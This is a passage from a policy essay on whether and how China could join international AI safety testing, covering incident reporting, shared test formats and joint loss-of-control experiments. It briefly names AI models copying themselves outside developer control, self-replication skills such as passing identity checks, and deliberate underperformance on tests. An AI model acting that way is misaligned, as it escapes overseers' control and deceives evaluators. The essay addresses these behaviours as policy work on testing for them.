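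The investor Stephen Wu asked what counts as an "incident" and who answers at each end. A short first list could cover an agent that has entered a foreign network, a stolen model, and a model copying itself outside its developer's control. A message about an incident would need to state which systems were affected, whether the agent was still running, and how to stop it.

Formats should be the easiest to agree on, because Chinese testers can already use NIST's draft and the Network's guide, which are both public. Counts of attempts and successes for each task would be a good place to start.

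Loss-of-control tests are the best subject for joint work, since neither government would benefit from a model that escaped its developer. The work would still need limits, because some of the skills in AISI's self-replication tasks, such as passing identity checks, would also be useful to a criminal. Elicitation techniques need the same care, because the prompts and tools that reveal a model's hacking skill also make it better at hacking. Methods for detecting when a model deliberately underperforms would be safer to exchange.

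A sensible first experiment would copy the one Singapore and South Korea ran in 2026. A Chinese laboratory and Singapore's institute could each build a loss-of-control test from the same description, run it on the same open-weight model and compare full records. Because both would use identical weights, they could attribute any difference in results to the tests.

### Whether to bring China in

The best argument for including China is that the danger doesn't depend on who built the model. A criminal can use a Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American hospital, and safeguards in California don't prevent either attack. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are starting to agree on catastrophic risks even as their technology splits apart. The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua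 University have lasted for years because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust", according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

Those who want to exclude China also have serious reasons. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology, so many officials would suspect a Chinese tester with early access to an American model of spying. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for AI-based attacks. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

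Critics also point out that a government could hide bad results or claim to have done tests it never ran. This objection is weaker for Chinese open-weight models than for closed ones, because foreign institutes can download the open models and check the results themselves. Chinese institutes would find it harder to check American results for closed models, because neither the developer nor the US government is likely to give them the access they would need. The Chinese government might reasonably object to accepting American tests that it cannot repeat.

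Admitting China to the Network as a full member would probably do more harm than good at present. Members would stop sharing some material if China joined, and CAISI would find it hard to work with a government whose systems it has orders to examine for backdoors. A separate technical exchange on incidents, formats and loss of control would avoid both problems. It could include Singapore or another member that has run joint tests, so that the work would not depend entirely on relations between Washington and Beijing.

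China's own policy may change what it can contribute to common testing. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can hack. If the controls covered published weights, they could slow the spread of the most dangerous open models, but foreign institutes would then have to ask for access to those models, as they already do with American ones.
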